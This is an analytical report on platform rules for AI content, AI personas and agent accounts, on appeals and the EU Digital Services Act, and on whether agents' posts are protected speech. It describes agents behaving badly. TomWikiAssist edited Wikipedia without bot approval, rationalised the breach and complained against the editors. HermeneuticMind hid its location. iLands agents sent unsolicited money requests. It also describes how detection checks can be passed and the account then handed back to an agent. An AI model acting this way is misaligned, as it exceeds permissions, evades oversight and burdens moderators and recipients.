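The study records what platforms wrote, which may differ from what they did, and several have changed their rules since.

### Rules about AI-made content

Under Meta's latest rule, which took effect on Instagram and Facebook in December 2026, the person who posts must label photorealistic images and video, and realistic-sounding audio, if AI generated them and users could reasonably mistake them for authentic recordings. Cartoons and minor edits are exempt, according to *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026). When Instagram detects an unlabelled post of this kind, it leaves the post up but stops recommending it and notifies the creator, who can add the label or ask for a review. If a creator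 repeatedly fails to label such posts, Instagram can stop recommending the whole account. Adding a label does not reduce a post's reach. Meta previously required labels for realistic video and audio but not for still images, according to its help page.

Enforcement depends on detection, which relies partly on signals that AI tools embed in the files they produce. Instagram admits that its systems will make mistakes, and in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, Hutchinson (2026) expects more false positives as enforcement expands. In *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, Harrison Dupré (2026) doubts that Meta will enforce the rule well, given how much misleading AI material its platforms already carry. Someone who deliberately strips the signals from a file is probably more likely to escape the penalty than an honest creator who forgets to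 add the label.

For agents, the more important gap is that Meta's rule doesn't cover text. Gupta reports that TikTok's labelling rule also exempts scripts, captions and hashtags. One practical reason to exempt text is that software still can't identify AI writing reliably and would penalise many people by mistake. But the Zurich researchers' comments on Reddit, MJ Rathbun's attack on a programmer and the iLands emails were all text, so a rule like Meta's would have applied to none of them.

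X does most of the labelling itself. In the 2025 study, X, LinkedIn, Pinterest and XHamster were the four platforms that labelled AI content automatically without requiring users to disclose it. The labels X was testing in November 2026 also describe how the author used AI and why the system flagged the post, so that the author can dispute a specific claim, and X hopes to use the disputes to train its detector, Hutchinson reports. X imposes no penalty beyond the label, though readers may be less willing to share a labelled post.

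X does require disclosure in one narrow case. Since March 2026, a user who posts an AI-generated video of an armed conflict without saying so loses their share of X's advertising revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they do it again. The video can stay up (404 Media, 2026). The rule covers only creators in X's revenue-sharing programme, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026), so it doesn't penalise a government propagandist who never joined.

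Other platforms penalise AI content even if nobody hides that it is AI-generated. Gupta reports that Snapchat stopped recommending fully AI-generated videos in its Spotlight feed in August 2026, although videos that people edit with Snapchat's own AI tools still qualify. YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers under a policy against mass-produced, templated videos with no human creative input. LinkedIn added a button in July that lets users report that a post "seems like AI slop". Users make these reports based on their impression of the writing, so people who write like a chatbot may be reported too.

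### Rules about AI personas

Under Instagram's persona rule, which dates from 31 August 2026, the owner of a profile that features an AI-generated person must add an "AI-generated profile" label. If they don't, Instagram limits how often it recommends the profile in Reels, Explore and the main feed until they add the label or win an appeal. Clarke notes that this can hurt an influencer who depends on recommendations to find new followers, even though the account stays open. Hutchinson reports that Facebook now has an equivalent label for Pages and limits the reach of those that regularly show an AI-generated person without it.

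Instagram's explanation is a simple version of the argument from deception. Android Central's *Is it AI?* reports that users had complained about following someone who seemed human and later discovering that the person was AI-generated.

This rule depends on whether the person in the pictures exists. The agency has to label Lena's profile even if its staff write every caption and answer every message. A real singer who hands her account to an AI agent does not have to label it, because the face on the profile is hers and creators who merely use AI tools are exempt. If the agent then chats with fans in her name, those fans are arguably worse off than Lena's followers, since they believe they are talking to someone they admire. The rule also does not cover accounts that show no face, like "cat_lover_82".

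### Rules about accounts that software runs

X has detailed rules for automated accounts, whether or not they use AI, and puts most of the duties on the operator. Its developer guidelines require each account to display an "Automated" label, state in its profile that it is a bot and who operates it, and link to an account that a human manages. When the operator turns on the label, X publicly connects the two accounts, according to X's *About automated account labels*.

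X's *Automation rules*, updated in April 2026, also limit what an automated account may do. It may reply only to people who engaged with it first, and only once per interaction, and it may not like posts. An operator who wants AI to write the replies needs X's written approval beforehand, much as Wikipedia requires approval for bots. This requirement would apply to any of the 5,210 iLands agents active on X that reply to people. X can hide an offending account's posts from search results or suspend the account. An account risks permanent suspension if its software operates the website directly instead of using X's official programming interface.

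This leaves an agent with far less freedom than a person. The tenant can open X in a browser, search for "rent cap" and argue with everyone she finds. If the campaigner's agent did the same, even politely and accurately, it would break the rules by using the browser, by replying to people who hadn't contacted it and, unless X had approved it, by writing its replies with AI.

The association's secretary is harder to classify. He uses AI to draft replies but publishes each one himself, so he probably isn't running what X calls an "automated reply bot". If he started approving 200 drafts a day without reading them, the account would behave like one, but X's wording doesn't make clear whether approving each draft would still make the account human-run.

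X forbids automated posts about trending topics, which is close to a content rule for software. If rents are trending, a tenant may post about them, but a campaigner's agent may not, even if it has a label, an approved purpose and a known operator. The rule probably exists because automated posts can make a subject look more popular than it is. But X separately bans near-identical posts across several accounts, which deals with the crudest form of that problem, and a single agent that posts once about rents does not distort how popular the subject looks.

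X also offers a type of account specifically for bots. It has no password, so nobody can log in to it by hand, and it automatically carries an "Automated by" label with the owner's handle. A project can have one such account by default. The permissions X lists let these accounts read posts and exchange direct messages but not publish posts, so the campaigner's agent could not campaign publicly from one.

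When an unlabeled account's activity looks automated, X can challenge it by asking for a selfie video or a check with Face ID or Touch ID, Apple's face and fingerprint scanners. X also plans to accept a hand wave in front of a camera, according to Hutchinson.

Reddit introduced a similar combination in March 2026, which its chief executive, Steve Huffman, announced under the headline "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)" (PPC Land, 2026). Developers can register permitted automated accounts, which then carry an "App" label. The label has appeared on account profiles since 31 March, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Huffman said he wanted users to know "when you're talking to a person and when you're not", as quoted by Social Media Today.

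If an account without the label behaves suspiciously, Reddit may ask for evidence that a person is behind it. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) lists unusually fast posting as one trigger and says accounts face restrictions if they fail the check. The marketing agency Foundation reports that signs of "web agents" (agents that work through a browser) can also prompt a check. Reddit still enforces its rules mostly through ordinary removal, taking down an average of 100,000 bot and spam accounts a day.

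Reddit's approach is nearly the reverse of Meta's. Gupta notes that Reddit has no sitewide policy on AI-generated content and leaves such rules to the volunteers who moderate each forum. A person who pastes a chatbot's answer into a Reddit thread may therefore break no sitewide rule, while an agent that posts the same answer should carry a label. Instagram's AI rules require a label from a person who posts a realistic AI picture, but not from an agent that posts only text and shows no invented face.

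GitHub, where programmers share and review code, doesn't allow software to register an account under its terms of service. A person may set up a "machine account" for software to use, but must accept the terms on its behalf and take responsibility for what it does. In its guide for developers, Bluesky says bots should interact only with users who have tagged them, and warns that it may take down bots that approach others. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members to use unauthorised bots to post, comment or send messages, which would rule out most agent accounts there, regardless of what they posted.

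On Mastodon, an account's owner can flag it as automated by ticking a box in the profile settings, which displays a badge on the account. The software doesn't enforce use of the flag. Each server's administrators decide whether to require it and whether to suspend accounts without it, so a bot allowed on one server may be barred from another. The server datasci.social, for example, allows only humans.

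### People posing as agents on Moltbook

Moltbook had the opposite rule to datasci.social. Agents were supposed to post and people were supposed to watch. But an agent posted by sending a request to Moltbook's server, and a person could send the same request. The security firm Wiz found that the site had no way to check whether an AI or a person was behind an "agent".

Nobody has established how much of Moltbook's content people wrote. Li's timing study classed 54.8% of the accounts it could measure as human-influenced. That group could include both owners who typed posts and published them under an agent's name and owners who only told an agent what to write about. Only the former were posing as agents, so their share is probably well below 54.8%.

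People seem to have helped produce much of what made the site famous. Li looked at six viral episodes, including one in which agents appeared to found a religion, and could not trace any of them to a clearly autonomous account. Readers found those posts remarkable because they believed machines had written them. On Reddit, the Zurich researchers' invented trauma counsellor was persuasive partly because readers believed the counsellor was human. People will misrepresent an account as human or AI, depending on which gets them more attention or trust.

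Platforms can't easily fix this by testing accounts. The campaigner could pass X's check by waving at the camera, then hand the account back to the agent. A site for agents could set a puzzle too hard for people to solve in two seconds, but a person posing as an agent could give it to a chatbot. Either test shows only that a person or an AI was available during the test, not who writes the account's posts.

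A rule that depends on account type works best on operators who are willing to declare their agents, but it can also discourage them from doing so. On X, an operator who labels an agent accepts tight limits on its replies. If the operator conceals the agent instead, it can reply to strangers as freely as a person until X notices. That may take a while, because people often reply to strangers too, so the replies alone don't show which accounts are bots.

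## Suspending an agent and hearing its appeal

When a platform suspends a person, fair procedure usually means telling them which rule they broke and letting them contest the decision. An agent can read the reasons, quote the rules and send a polite appeal within seconds. It is less clear whether anyone is entitled to that hearing, and who should bear the burden of providing it. Wikipedia's volunteers faced both questions in March 2026, when they blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist.

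### TomWikiAssist on Wikipedia

According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the account began editing articles on AI safety and long-term forecasting in the first week of March. It also wrote several new articles, including "Constitutional AI", "Scalable Oversight" and "Long Bets". "Long Bets" was good enough to pass a casual check, but volunteers review every new article, and on 6 March they flagged the writing as AI-generated.

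The agent soon added a notice to its user page saying that an AI agent operated the account and took responsibility for checking its facts and sources. In *Being Flagged*, a post on its own blog, TomWikiAssist (2026) accepted the warning as reasonable and conceded that it should have disclosed that it was an AI from the start. It also claimed that it checked its citations against databases, so its errors were things like a wrong year rather than an invented source.

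An administrator then blocked the account for running an unapproved bot, regardless of whether its edits were accurate. In a later post, *What the CrabbyRathbun Post Missed*, TomWikiAssist (2026) wrote that it had known a bot account needed approval but had edited from an ordinary user account, reasoning that a user account was different. IBTimes UK's *Wikipedia Bans AI Agent for Spamming Articles* (2026) reports that the agent first defended this as a plausible reading of the rules and later attributed it to motivated reasoning.

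Wikipedia normally lets blocked users edit their own discussion page so that they can respond. Less than a week after the block, the administrator used that page to ask what the account had been for. In *The Interrogation*, TomWikiAssist (2026) says it answered that the operator had set a general direction, that it had picked the articles itself, and that the operator had not seen the edits before they went live. The agent also gave the operator's full name. The Wikipedian says nobody had asked for the name, but the agent says editors were already asking who ran the account.

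Next, the agent filed a complaint against the editors on the same page. It accused one editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", a slur for robots, and of harassment for interfering with its part in the discussion. It also argued that asking who its operator was was an attack on a private individual, although it had just named that person. Because the block prevented it from posting on the administrators' noticeboard, it asked any uninvolved editor to take the complaint there. Instead, an administrator removed its access to the discussion page.

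In *The Interrogation*, which it published on 12 March, the agent calls the block "Fair" but the questions hostile, and doesn't mention the conduct complaint. The agent also posted about the affair on Moltbook.

The operator, Bryan Jacobs, is chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial firm. He told 404 Media that Wikipedia lacked important material and that he had thought the agent could do a decent job of adding it. He called the ban an "overreaction" and said he "might have suggested" that the agent write about the experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). Beutler Ink's *Wikipedia's Zero Tolerance AI Policy* recounts that he later told Nieman Lab the editors had seemed "quite disoriented and terrified".

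His remark about the blog matters to anyone judging an agent's appeal, because outsiders can't tell how much of the grievance was his. The agent's explanation of why it skipped the approval process is also weak evidence, since a model can write a plausible reason for an action afterwards whether or not it acted for that reason. The agent's instructions and logs would be better evidence, but the operator has them.

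### Bot approval and the ban on AI-written text

Wikipedia's bot policy predates agents like this one. It treats a program as a bot if the program needs no human decisions after launch. Before a bot may edit, its operator must apply to the Bot Approvals Group, a panel of technically skilled volunteers, and state precisely what the bot will do. Operators should be experienced editors in good standing, and they must show that the bot is harmless, useful and limited to tasks that other editors agree on. The group typically allows a short, monitored trial, during which the operator fixes any mistakes. Approval covers a single task, so a new task usually needs a new application. Any administrator may block an unapproved bot immediately.

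An editor quoted in the policy says that approval is like a driving licence, and that people who drive without one can get into trouble even if they drive well. That is a fair reply to TomWikiAssist's point that its edits were accurate. Reviewers can't check every edit by software that works around the clock, so they check the operator and the task beforehand.

Under the policy, operators are also responsible for everything their bots do, and should not use a bot's account to answer messages about it. By those rules, Jacobs rather than the bot should have come to discuss the block. He could have used his own account and applied for approval, though he would probably have failed, since the group can quickly turn down controversial requests from new editors.

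The editors were entitled to answers to some of their questions. A bot's user page must prominently identify the operator's Wikipedia account, but that account can be pseudonymous. According to *The Interrogation*, one editor also asked for the operator's GitHub and LinkedIn accounts. That request went beyond the bot policy and came close to breaking Wikipedia's rule against exposing users' real identities, so the agent's complaint about it had some merit.

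On 20 March, English Wikipedia banned using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Editors may still use them for translation and to suggest corrections to their own writing, as long as the model adds no content. Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, reports that the previous guideline had banned only new articles generated from scratch. Editors approved the change by 40 votes to 2. Semafor's *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles* (2026) cites an editor who said the mood had shifted from "cautious optimism" to "genuine worry". Ilyas Lebleu, who proposed the rule, argued that an agent can "run wild 24 hours per day" and disrupt the site more than a person with an AI tool could.

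The new rule is the same for everyone. The tenant could have an AI correct the grammar of a paragraph she had written for an article, but the secretary could not post an AI's draft there, even after reading it carefully. But the rule bars an agent from nearly all article writing, because a model produces every sentence it writes. Even an agent approved as a bot could do maintenance work but could not have written "Long Bets".

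Neither rule helps moderators spot an agent that doesn't disclose that it is one. In a discussion that began in mid-February, some editors argued that a ban on "bot-like editing" already covered agents, while others pointed out that an agent can edit at a human pace, as TomWikiAssist had. On 19 March, editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections to hide its location. It stopped editing, administrators blocked it, and it made no appeal.

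### The agents of August and September 2026

Wikipedia's editors spent days on one talkative agent, and by late summer some people were hearing from dozens. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle*, counted more than a dozen emails from iLands agents in the six weeks to 15 September. One agent, Yun, whose profile picture looked like a child, wrote that it had received no orders in 26 days and that looking for work was "a survival mechanic for me". Yun also wrote that one outlet had a published policy against AI-written submissions, "so I didn't pitch". If that is true, a written rule was enough to stop this agent from pitching there.

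Many of the senders disclosed that they were AIs. In *When the Senders Are Machines*, Kgomo describes an email from 8 September in which the sender criticised the positioning of a publishing tool, offered to write a short memo about it, disclosed being an AI and closed with "no is a complete answer". On its own, the message was more courteous than most sales email. Koebler reports that Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness, received about 40 emails in the week from 9 September, some within half an hour of each other, and that most asked for money in some way.

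The founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and wrote that a review had found "no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". iLands added a link that lets people unsubscribe from all its agents at once, and Tang said it was considering limits on how often agents write and how many can contact the same person. Tang's finding may well be correct, but it doesn't clear the company, because iLands had set the agents up to need income, which gave them a reason to send sales emails without being told to.

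The platform has grown quickly. Tang's statement about its token system, which Smith copied on 10 September, put the number of agents at more than 27,000, of which 173 were in "Deep Rest", a recoverable pause for agents that have run out of tokens. By 23 October, iLands' *The User-Generated Agent Network* listed nearly three times as many active agents and about 3.3 million pieces of content, though some items may be counted twice. Among the successes the company advertises, an agent called Arden earned $25 for a history of the Hoosac Tunnel, and one called Pip won a paid commission from a philosopher it had emailed, so not everyone who receives an agent's email is annoyed by it.

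In the same weeks, volunteer-run Mastodon servers were dealing with a different problem, mass sign-ups. Szell (2026) blamed AI bots for the surge in sign-up attempts that led datasci.social to adopt its "Only human users" rule on 30 August. *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), published on 11 September by IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, described a campaign to create accounts in bulk on such servers. One administrator had rejected dozens of sign-ups by hand before setting up a filter, which stopped 59 attempts in about eight hours. The campaign's methods changed several times within days. IFTAS does not say that AI agents were involved, and an ordinary script can open accounts in bulk. Neither source connects the sign-ups to iLands.

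Between those two dates, an agent disputed its suspension from Toot Wales clause by clause. It also emailed the server's help line, and jaz (2026) complained of being "rules-lawyered". A person who had lost an account might do the same, and most people would think they deserved an answer. But a person does it once, when it matters to them, whereas an operator can have agents routinely contest every suspension.

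### What a thousand appeals would cost

As an illustration, suppose a server suspends 1,000 agents and each one appeals. If a volunteer needs five minutes to read an appeal, look at the account and reply, the appeals take about 83 hours. At 15 dollars an hour, that work would be worth roughly 1,250 dollars. If an agent can write an appeal for one cent, all 1,000 cost their operators 10 dollars.

Five minutes per appeal is probably too low an estimate for an agent that argues back, as TomWikiAssist did. Even at that rate, the 59 sign-up attempts that the administrator's filter stopped over eight hours would have created nearly five hours of work if each had led to an appeal.

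The delay also hurts people. If the server has suspended 50 people by mistake as well, their appeals alone would take about four hours. In a shared queue with the agents' appeals, the total is 87.5 hours. A volunteer who gives ten hours a week would need almost nine weeks to clear it, and some of those people would have given up by then.

Charging for appeals would deter agents, but also people with little money. Grouping appeals by operator would help more. If 20 operators ran all 1,000 agents and each operator could file one appeal for all its accounts, review time would fall to 100 minutes, provided the reasons for suspension were the same. The server's moderators can do this only if they know which accounts have the same operator.

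### Who is owed reasons under the Digital Services Act

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give a user reasons when they remove or demote the user's content, cut off payments or suspend an account because the user supplied something illegal or against the terms. These reasons must include the facts, the rule, any use of automation and how to challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints about such decisions free of charge for at least six months. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, so platforms can't leave them entirely to software.

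Appeals therefore take a platform more work than statements of reasons. It can generate 1,000 statements automatically, but Article 20 requires it to involve staff in appeals. Small companies are exempt from the appeals requirement. Many volunteer-run servers may fall outside the Act altogether, since it covers services normally provided for payment. Wikipedia is large enough for the Act's strictest tier, but the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts it, leaves editorial rules to volunteers. It is unclear whether a block by a volunteer administrator, under a rule that volunteers wrote, counts as a decision by the host.

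Only natural or legal persons hold these rights, so TomWikiAssist would have none. If an agent runs the campaigner's account and a platform suspends the account, the platform must give the campaigner its reasons, and the campaigner can complain. But the platform will normally send the reasons to the email address on file, and the agent may be the one reading that inbox.

Article 20 does not stop a person from using software to write a complaint, so an appeal from the campaigner's agent is best treated as her own if she authorised it. She checks on the agent only once a week, so she may not know about the appeal. A platform could ask her to confirm it before staff review it. An agent with access to her email could also give that confirmation, so this check would filter out appeals from careless operators more reliably than those from determined ones.

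The operator of an unattributed agent also has these rights. People who use a platform under a pseudonym can still receive reasons, as long as the platform has an electronic way to contact them. The operator of the account that accused the landlord of fraud could complain without giving a name, although the complaint would carry less weight if nobody were willing to produce the evidence.

Article 17 doesn't require a platform to give reasons when it acts against deceptive high-volume commercial content, and the Act's preamble mentions bots and fake accounts as typical means of spreading it. Praise for a product from a thousand fake customers would qualify. Pitches like those from iLands might not, even if the agents posted thousands of them on a social network, because an agent that says it is an AI looking for work isn't obviously deceiving anyone.

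The Act also lets platforms warn people who often submit manifestly unfounded complaints and then stop processing their complaints. This would help with a single agent that appeals every day, but it would do little about 1,000 agents that appeal once each, unless the platform can show that they share an operator.

Both articles leave a further gap because they apply when the platform objects to information that the user provided. Suppose a large platform had datasci.social's rule and suspended an account only because an agent ran it, though every post was lawful and on topic. The platform could argue that it owed neither reasons nor an appeal because it had objected to who was posting, not to any information. The operator could reply that signing up as a human was itself false information. The articles don't settle this, but the platform's reading would be bad for people suspended by mistake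 as bots, who would lose the right to reasons and an appeal because of the error they wanted to challenge.

### Penalties for the account, the operator or the software

| Penalty falls on | What the platform does | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account | Suspends one account | Works at once, even if the operator is unknown | The operator can open another |
| The operator | Suspends all of a person's agents, or bars them from running any | Gives operators a reason to supervise their agents | The platform has to know who the operator is |
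| The agent software | Refuses all agents from one program or hosting company | Stops many agents together | Shuts out operators who have broken no rule |

Suspending the account makes sense as a first step because it is quick and easy to reverse. Wikipedia needed nothing more to protect its articles, and the agent's move to a blog did not harm the encyclopedia. A platform can reasonably suspend an account before hearing from anyone, as long as it hears from the operator soon afterwards.

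Penalizing the operator needs more care. Wikipedia's bot policy provides for sanctions against people who run unapproved bots, which is reasonable because they decide whether to apply for approval. But a moderator may know the operator's name only from the agent, which may have the wrong person or may have been told to name a rival. Acting on that alone could punish someone who had never heard of the account. The platform should first contact the named person privately and look for evidence other than the agent's word. An operator with ten agents also shouldn't automatically lose all of them because one broke a rule. If all ten have the same instructions, the others will probably break it too, and it is sensible to pause them together. If they do separate jobs, Wikipedia's practice of approving each task is a better model.

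Penalties for software are the least precise. OpenClaw runs on its users' own computers, so banning it would affect many people who had done nothing wrong, while the offenders could switch to another program. Such penalties make more sense for iLands, where one company hosts the agents and can change how all of them behave. The unsubscribe link, which covers every iLands agent, helped people like Sebo more than blocking one sender at a time could. But a service that blocked iLands completely would also block an agent like Arden, whose customer wanted the work.

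Unlike a suspended person, who can promise to behave better, an agent can have its instructions edited, so a platform can also ask for that change. It could reopen the campaigner's account on condition that she changes the agent's instructions, then watch the agent for a week, much as the Bot Approvals Group runs a trial. The condition should be specific, such as "never reply to anyone who has not written first", because general encouragement had little effect on agents on Moltbook.

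### Whether agents should get no appeal

Moderators with a backlog may prefer to hear no appeals from agents at all. The argument for this runs as follows.

1. Appeals take up moderators' time, and agents can produce them at almost no cost.
2. Refusing to hear an agent wrongs nobody. *Objection: it can wrong the operator, who may have followed every rule.*
3. Moderators know which accounts are agents before they hear an appeal. *Objection: that is often what the appeal is about.*
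4. So a platform should refuse appeals from any account it has identified as an agent.

The cost example shows that the first premise is sound. The objection to the second premise matters most on platforms that allow agents. If X suspended the campaigner's properly labelled agent by mistake, she would lose an account she was entitled to run. On a server that admits only humans, she would have no such entitlement and could reasonably ask only which rule applied.

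The objection to the third premise is more serious, because platforms do mistake people for software. In the earlier example, banning appeals would save the volunteer 83 hours, but the 50 people would permanently lose their accounts, with no way to show that they were people. One Wikipedia editor thought the distinction made no practical difference, because a human who pretends to be an agent can be treated like one. That is true of someone who pretends, but not of someone who merely writes like a chatbot.

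A platform could refuse appeals only from accounts that have declared themselves agents, which would spare nearly all of those people. But an agent that admitted what it was, as TomWikiAssist did, would then lose the right to appeal, while one that claimed to be a retired teacher would keep it, so operators would soon learn not to declare their agents.

Platforms would do better to split the appeal into two stages. In the first, anyone could contest the finding that their account is run by an agent, and a moderator would review that question alone. If the finding stood, or if nobody disputed it, only the operator could appeal further, and could file a single appeal for all the accounts suspended for the same reason. Operators of declared agents could go straight to the second stage, so they would lose nothing by the disclosure.

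Dishonest agents could still flood the first stage by claiming to be people. If all 1,000 did so, the volunteer would be back to almost nine weeks of work. The scheme saves time only if real people can prove they are human in much less than five minutes, without giving up more privacy than the account is worth to them.

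## Whether an agent's posts are protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts governments, not companies or clubs, so X can suspend the campaigner's agent without violating it. The amendment matters when a legislature makes the rule. Suppose a state bans AI agents from posting about elections, and the campaigner, whose rent cap is on the ballot, sues. The court would have to decide whether the ban restricts anyone's speech and, if it does, whether the state has a good enough reason.

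### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

A law that restricts protected speech can still be constitutional. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), courts often judge such a law by one of two standards, which weigh how important the government's aim is and how closely the law fits that aim.

Strict scrutiny generally applies to laws that single out speech for its subject or message. Few laws pass this test, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive rule would do. Intermediate scrutiny generally applies to laws that restrict speech regardless of its content, such as limits on noise at night. It requires only an important interest, and the law may not restrict much more speech than necessary to serve that interest.

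A ban on agents' posts about elections would face strict scrutiny because it restricts posts by subject. A cap of 20 posts a day for each agent account would probably face intermediate scrutiny. But if agents' posts are not speech, both laws would need only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, which almost every law has.

### Platforms' editorial choices in Moody v. NetChoice

In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered two state laws that restricted content moderation. Florida's law barred platforms from banning political candidates or demoting their posts. Texas's law barred platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, asked the courts to strike down both laws entirely. All nine justices agreed to send the cases back because the lower courts had not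 examined everything the laws might cover, such as direct messages and online marketplaces.

Justice Elena Kagan went further in her majority opinion. She wrote that a platform makes expressive choices when it uses its own standards to decide which posts to show and in what order, and that a state may not override those choices to get a better balance of opinions. Justice Samuel Alito called this part nonbinding because the Court didn't need it to decide the cases, but Kagan and four other justices backed the whole opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC*. The Florida case is still unresolved. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that the district judge had declined to rule for either side without a trial but had again accepted that the First Amendment protects moderation.

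A state would have trouble forcing platforms to admit agents, because a law that required X, for example, to treat agents' posts like people's would replace X's editorial judgment with the state's. If an American server adopted datasci.social's "Only human users" rule, the Constitution would probably protect it.

The extent of this protection is disputed. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) reads the decision as covering only curation that enforces a platform's guidelines (*In NetChoice Cases Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*). The Court left open the status of feeds that simply follow what each user seems to like. In August 2026 a federal judge in California refused to block a state law that requires parental consent before a platform shows children algorithmic feeds (Law360, *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law*). The ruling described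 these feeds as a "mirror" of users' own interests (Stanciuc, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*, 2026). Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling protects a decision to block a post but not to recommend one. On the judge's reasoning, the First Amendment would protect X when it suspends an agent for breaking its automation rules, but perhaps not when its feed shows the agent's posts less often because people skip them.

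### Justice Barrett's question and the Garcia case

Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but asked in a separate opinion whether AI might change the answer. If a platform's owners write an algorithm to remove posts that support a certain candidate, the algorithm carries out a choice they made. But they might "hand the reins to an AI tool" and ask it to remove "hateful" content, as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy. Barrett left open whether any person has made an expressive choice if a language model then decides what is hateful. Her question concerned AI moderators, but it applies equally well to AI speakers, as when a campaigner chooses a goal and a model chooses the words.

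A federal court in Florida considered the question in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). The case was brought by the mother of a teenager who died by suicide after becoming attached to a Character.AI chatbot that played a *Game of Thrones* character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that users had a right to receive the chatbot's words. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights, much as a shop may challenge a law on behalf of its customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that early stage, that the output was speech. The company had compared its chatbot to video game characters, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining how they were similar. Conway cited Barrett's question and thought the chatbot closer to the AI that decides for itself what is hateful.

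The order let the lawsuit continue and left the constitutional question open. The case then settled, so no appeals court reviewed the order. Eric Goldman criticizes the order in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), arguing that strings of words are speech by definition and that the court should have asked whose speech they were. He also sees why the company relied on its users' rights, because claiming to be the speaker could hurt it in other suits, such as defamation cases. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free speech group FIRE, calls the court's First Amendment analysis cursory.

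By July 2026, courts had still given no definitive guidance on AI speech rights, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* In a pending case, a widow says ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the Florida State University shooting that killed her husband, and she disputes OpenAI's First Amendment defence (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). Elon Musk's company xAI has challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" technology, and Techdirt considers the ban far too broad. A September ruling against Musk's side seems to have been based on timing. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) criticises the court for treating a loss of speech rights as less urgent because the plaintiff took almost three months to sue. None of these cases concerns an agent that posts to strangers from its own account.

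### The arguments for protection

One argument treats AI as a tool that people speak with.

1. The First Amendment protects what people express with tools, such as cameras and printing presses.
2. An AI agent is a tool. *Objection: a photographer chooses the subject, while an agent may choose the subject, the words and the audience.*
3. So an agent's posts are the speech of the people who use it or built it.

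In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) compares making an AI model to editing a newspaper, since companies select its training data, set its objectives and decide what it should refuse to do. He rejects the objection that companies have too little choice over what the model says, because he thinks nobody can say how much choice is enough. The painter Jackson Pollock didn't know where each drop would land, and a parade is still expressive if the organisers let almost everyone march. Barthold argues that if a human made a choice somewhere in the process, a court should ask only whether the result is expressive.

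But Pollock saw the painting before he showed it, while the campaigner may never see her agent's posts. The companies' choices are also a weak basis for calling those posts the companies' speech. MJ Rathbun ran on models from several companies, and none of them would want to claim the agent's attack on a programmer as its own expression. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center was more cautious at a Congressional Internet Caucus Academy panel (2026) in September, saying that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not.

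The tool argument is stronger when it relies on the operator's choices. EFF, a digital rights group, told the *Garcia* court that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of its users as well as its creators. In an August 2026 decision on hacking, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, also treated agents as instruments. It held that when an agent accesses a computer system, the law regards a person as having accessed it, although Techdirt notes that it can be hard to say which person.

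The other main argument starts from the audience.

1. The First Amendment protects a right to receive information and ideas as well as a right to speak.
2. People can learn from a text and judge it for themselves, whatever its source. *Objection: in the cases that established this right, human beings were trying to communicate.*
3. So a law that stops agents from posting restricts the rights of people who would have read the posts.

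Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson made this argument in a 2023 article, *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. It has precedents in two Supreme Court cases. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law requiring people to return a postcard before the post office would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. In 1976, it protected advertisements of drug prices because consumers had an interest in knowing the prices. Lyons (2026), in *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, concludes that the law requires expression to communicate something but has never required a human author. One of his examples is a tenant who asks a chatbot about her legal rights.

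That example fits a chatbot better than an agent, because the tenant asked for the answer, while people who received emails from iLands agents had not asked for them. The Supreme Court applied listeners' rights to uninvited messages in *Martin v. Struthers* (1943), when it struck down a town's ban on door-to-door leafleting because each householder, rather than the town, should decide what to accept. By that reasoning, listeners' rights count against a state ban on agents' posts, but a reader can still block them.

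### The argument that nobody means the words

Peter Salib takes the opposite view in a 2024 article, *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*. His central argument is roughly this.

1. Words are someone's speech only if that person means to communicate something by them.
2. A model means nothing by its output, and neither its makers nor its users know in advance what a given output will contain. *Objection: a person who reads the output and then publishes it does know.*
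3. So the output is nobody's speech.

A law clinic at the University of Colorado, TLPC, made a similar argument to the *Garcia* court, saying that models generate text by statistical methods and without human intent. Salib adds that people can still read the human writing from which models learned, so they lose little if a law restricts the models. Salib's point is unconvincing for posts that contain new information. If the campaigner's agent compiles this week's rents from 300 advertisements, the result isn't in the training data.

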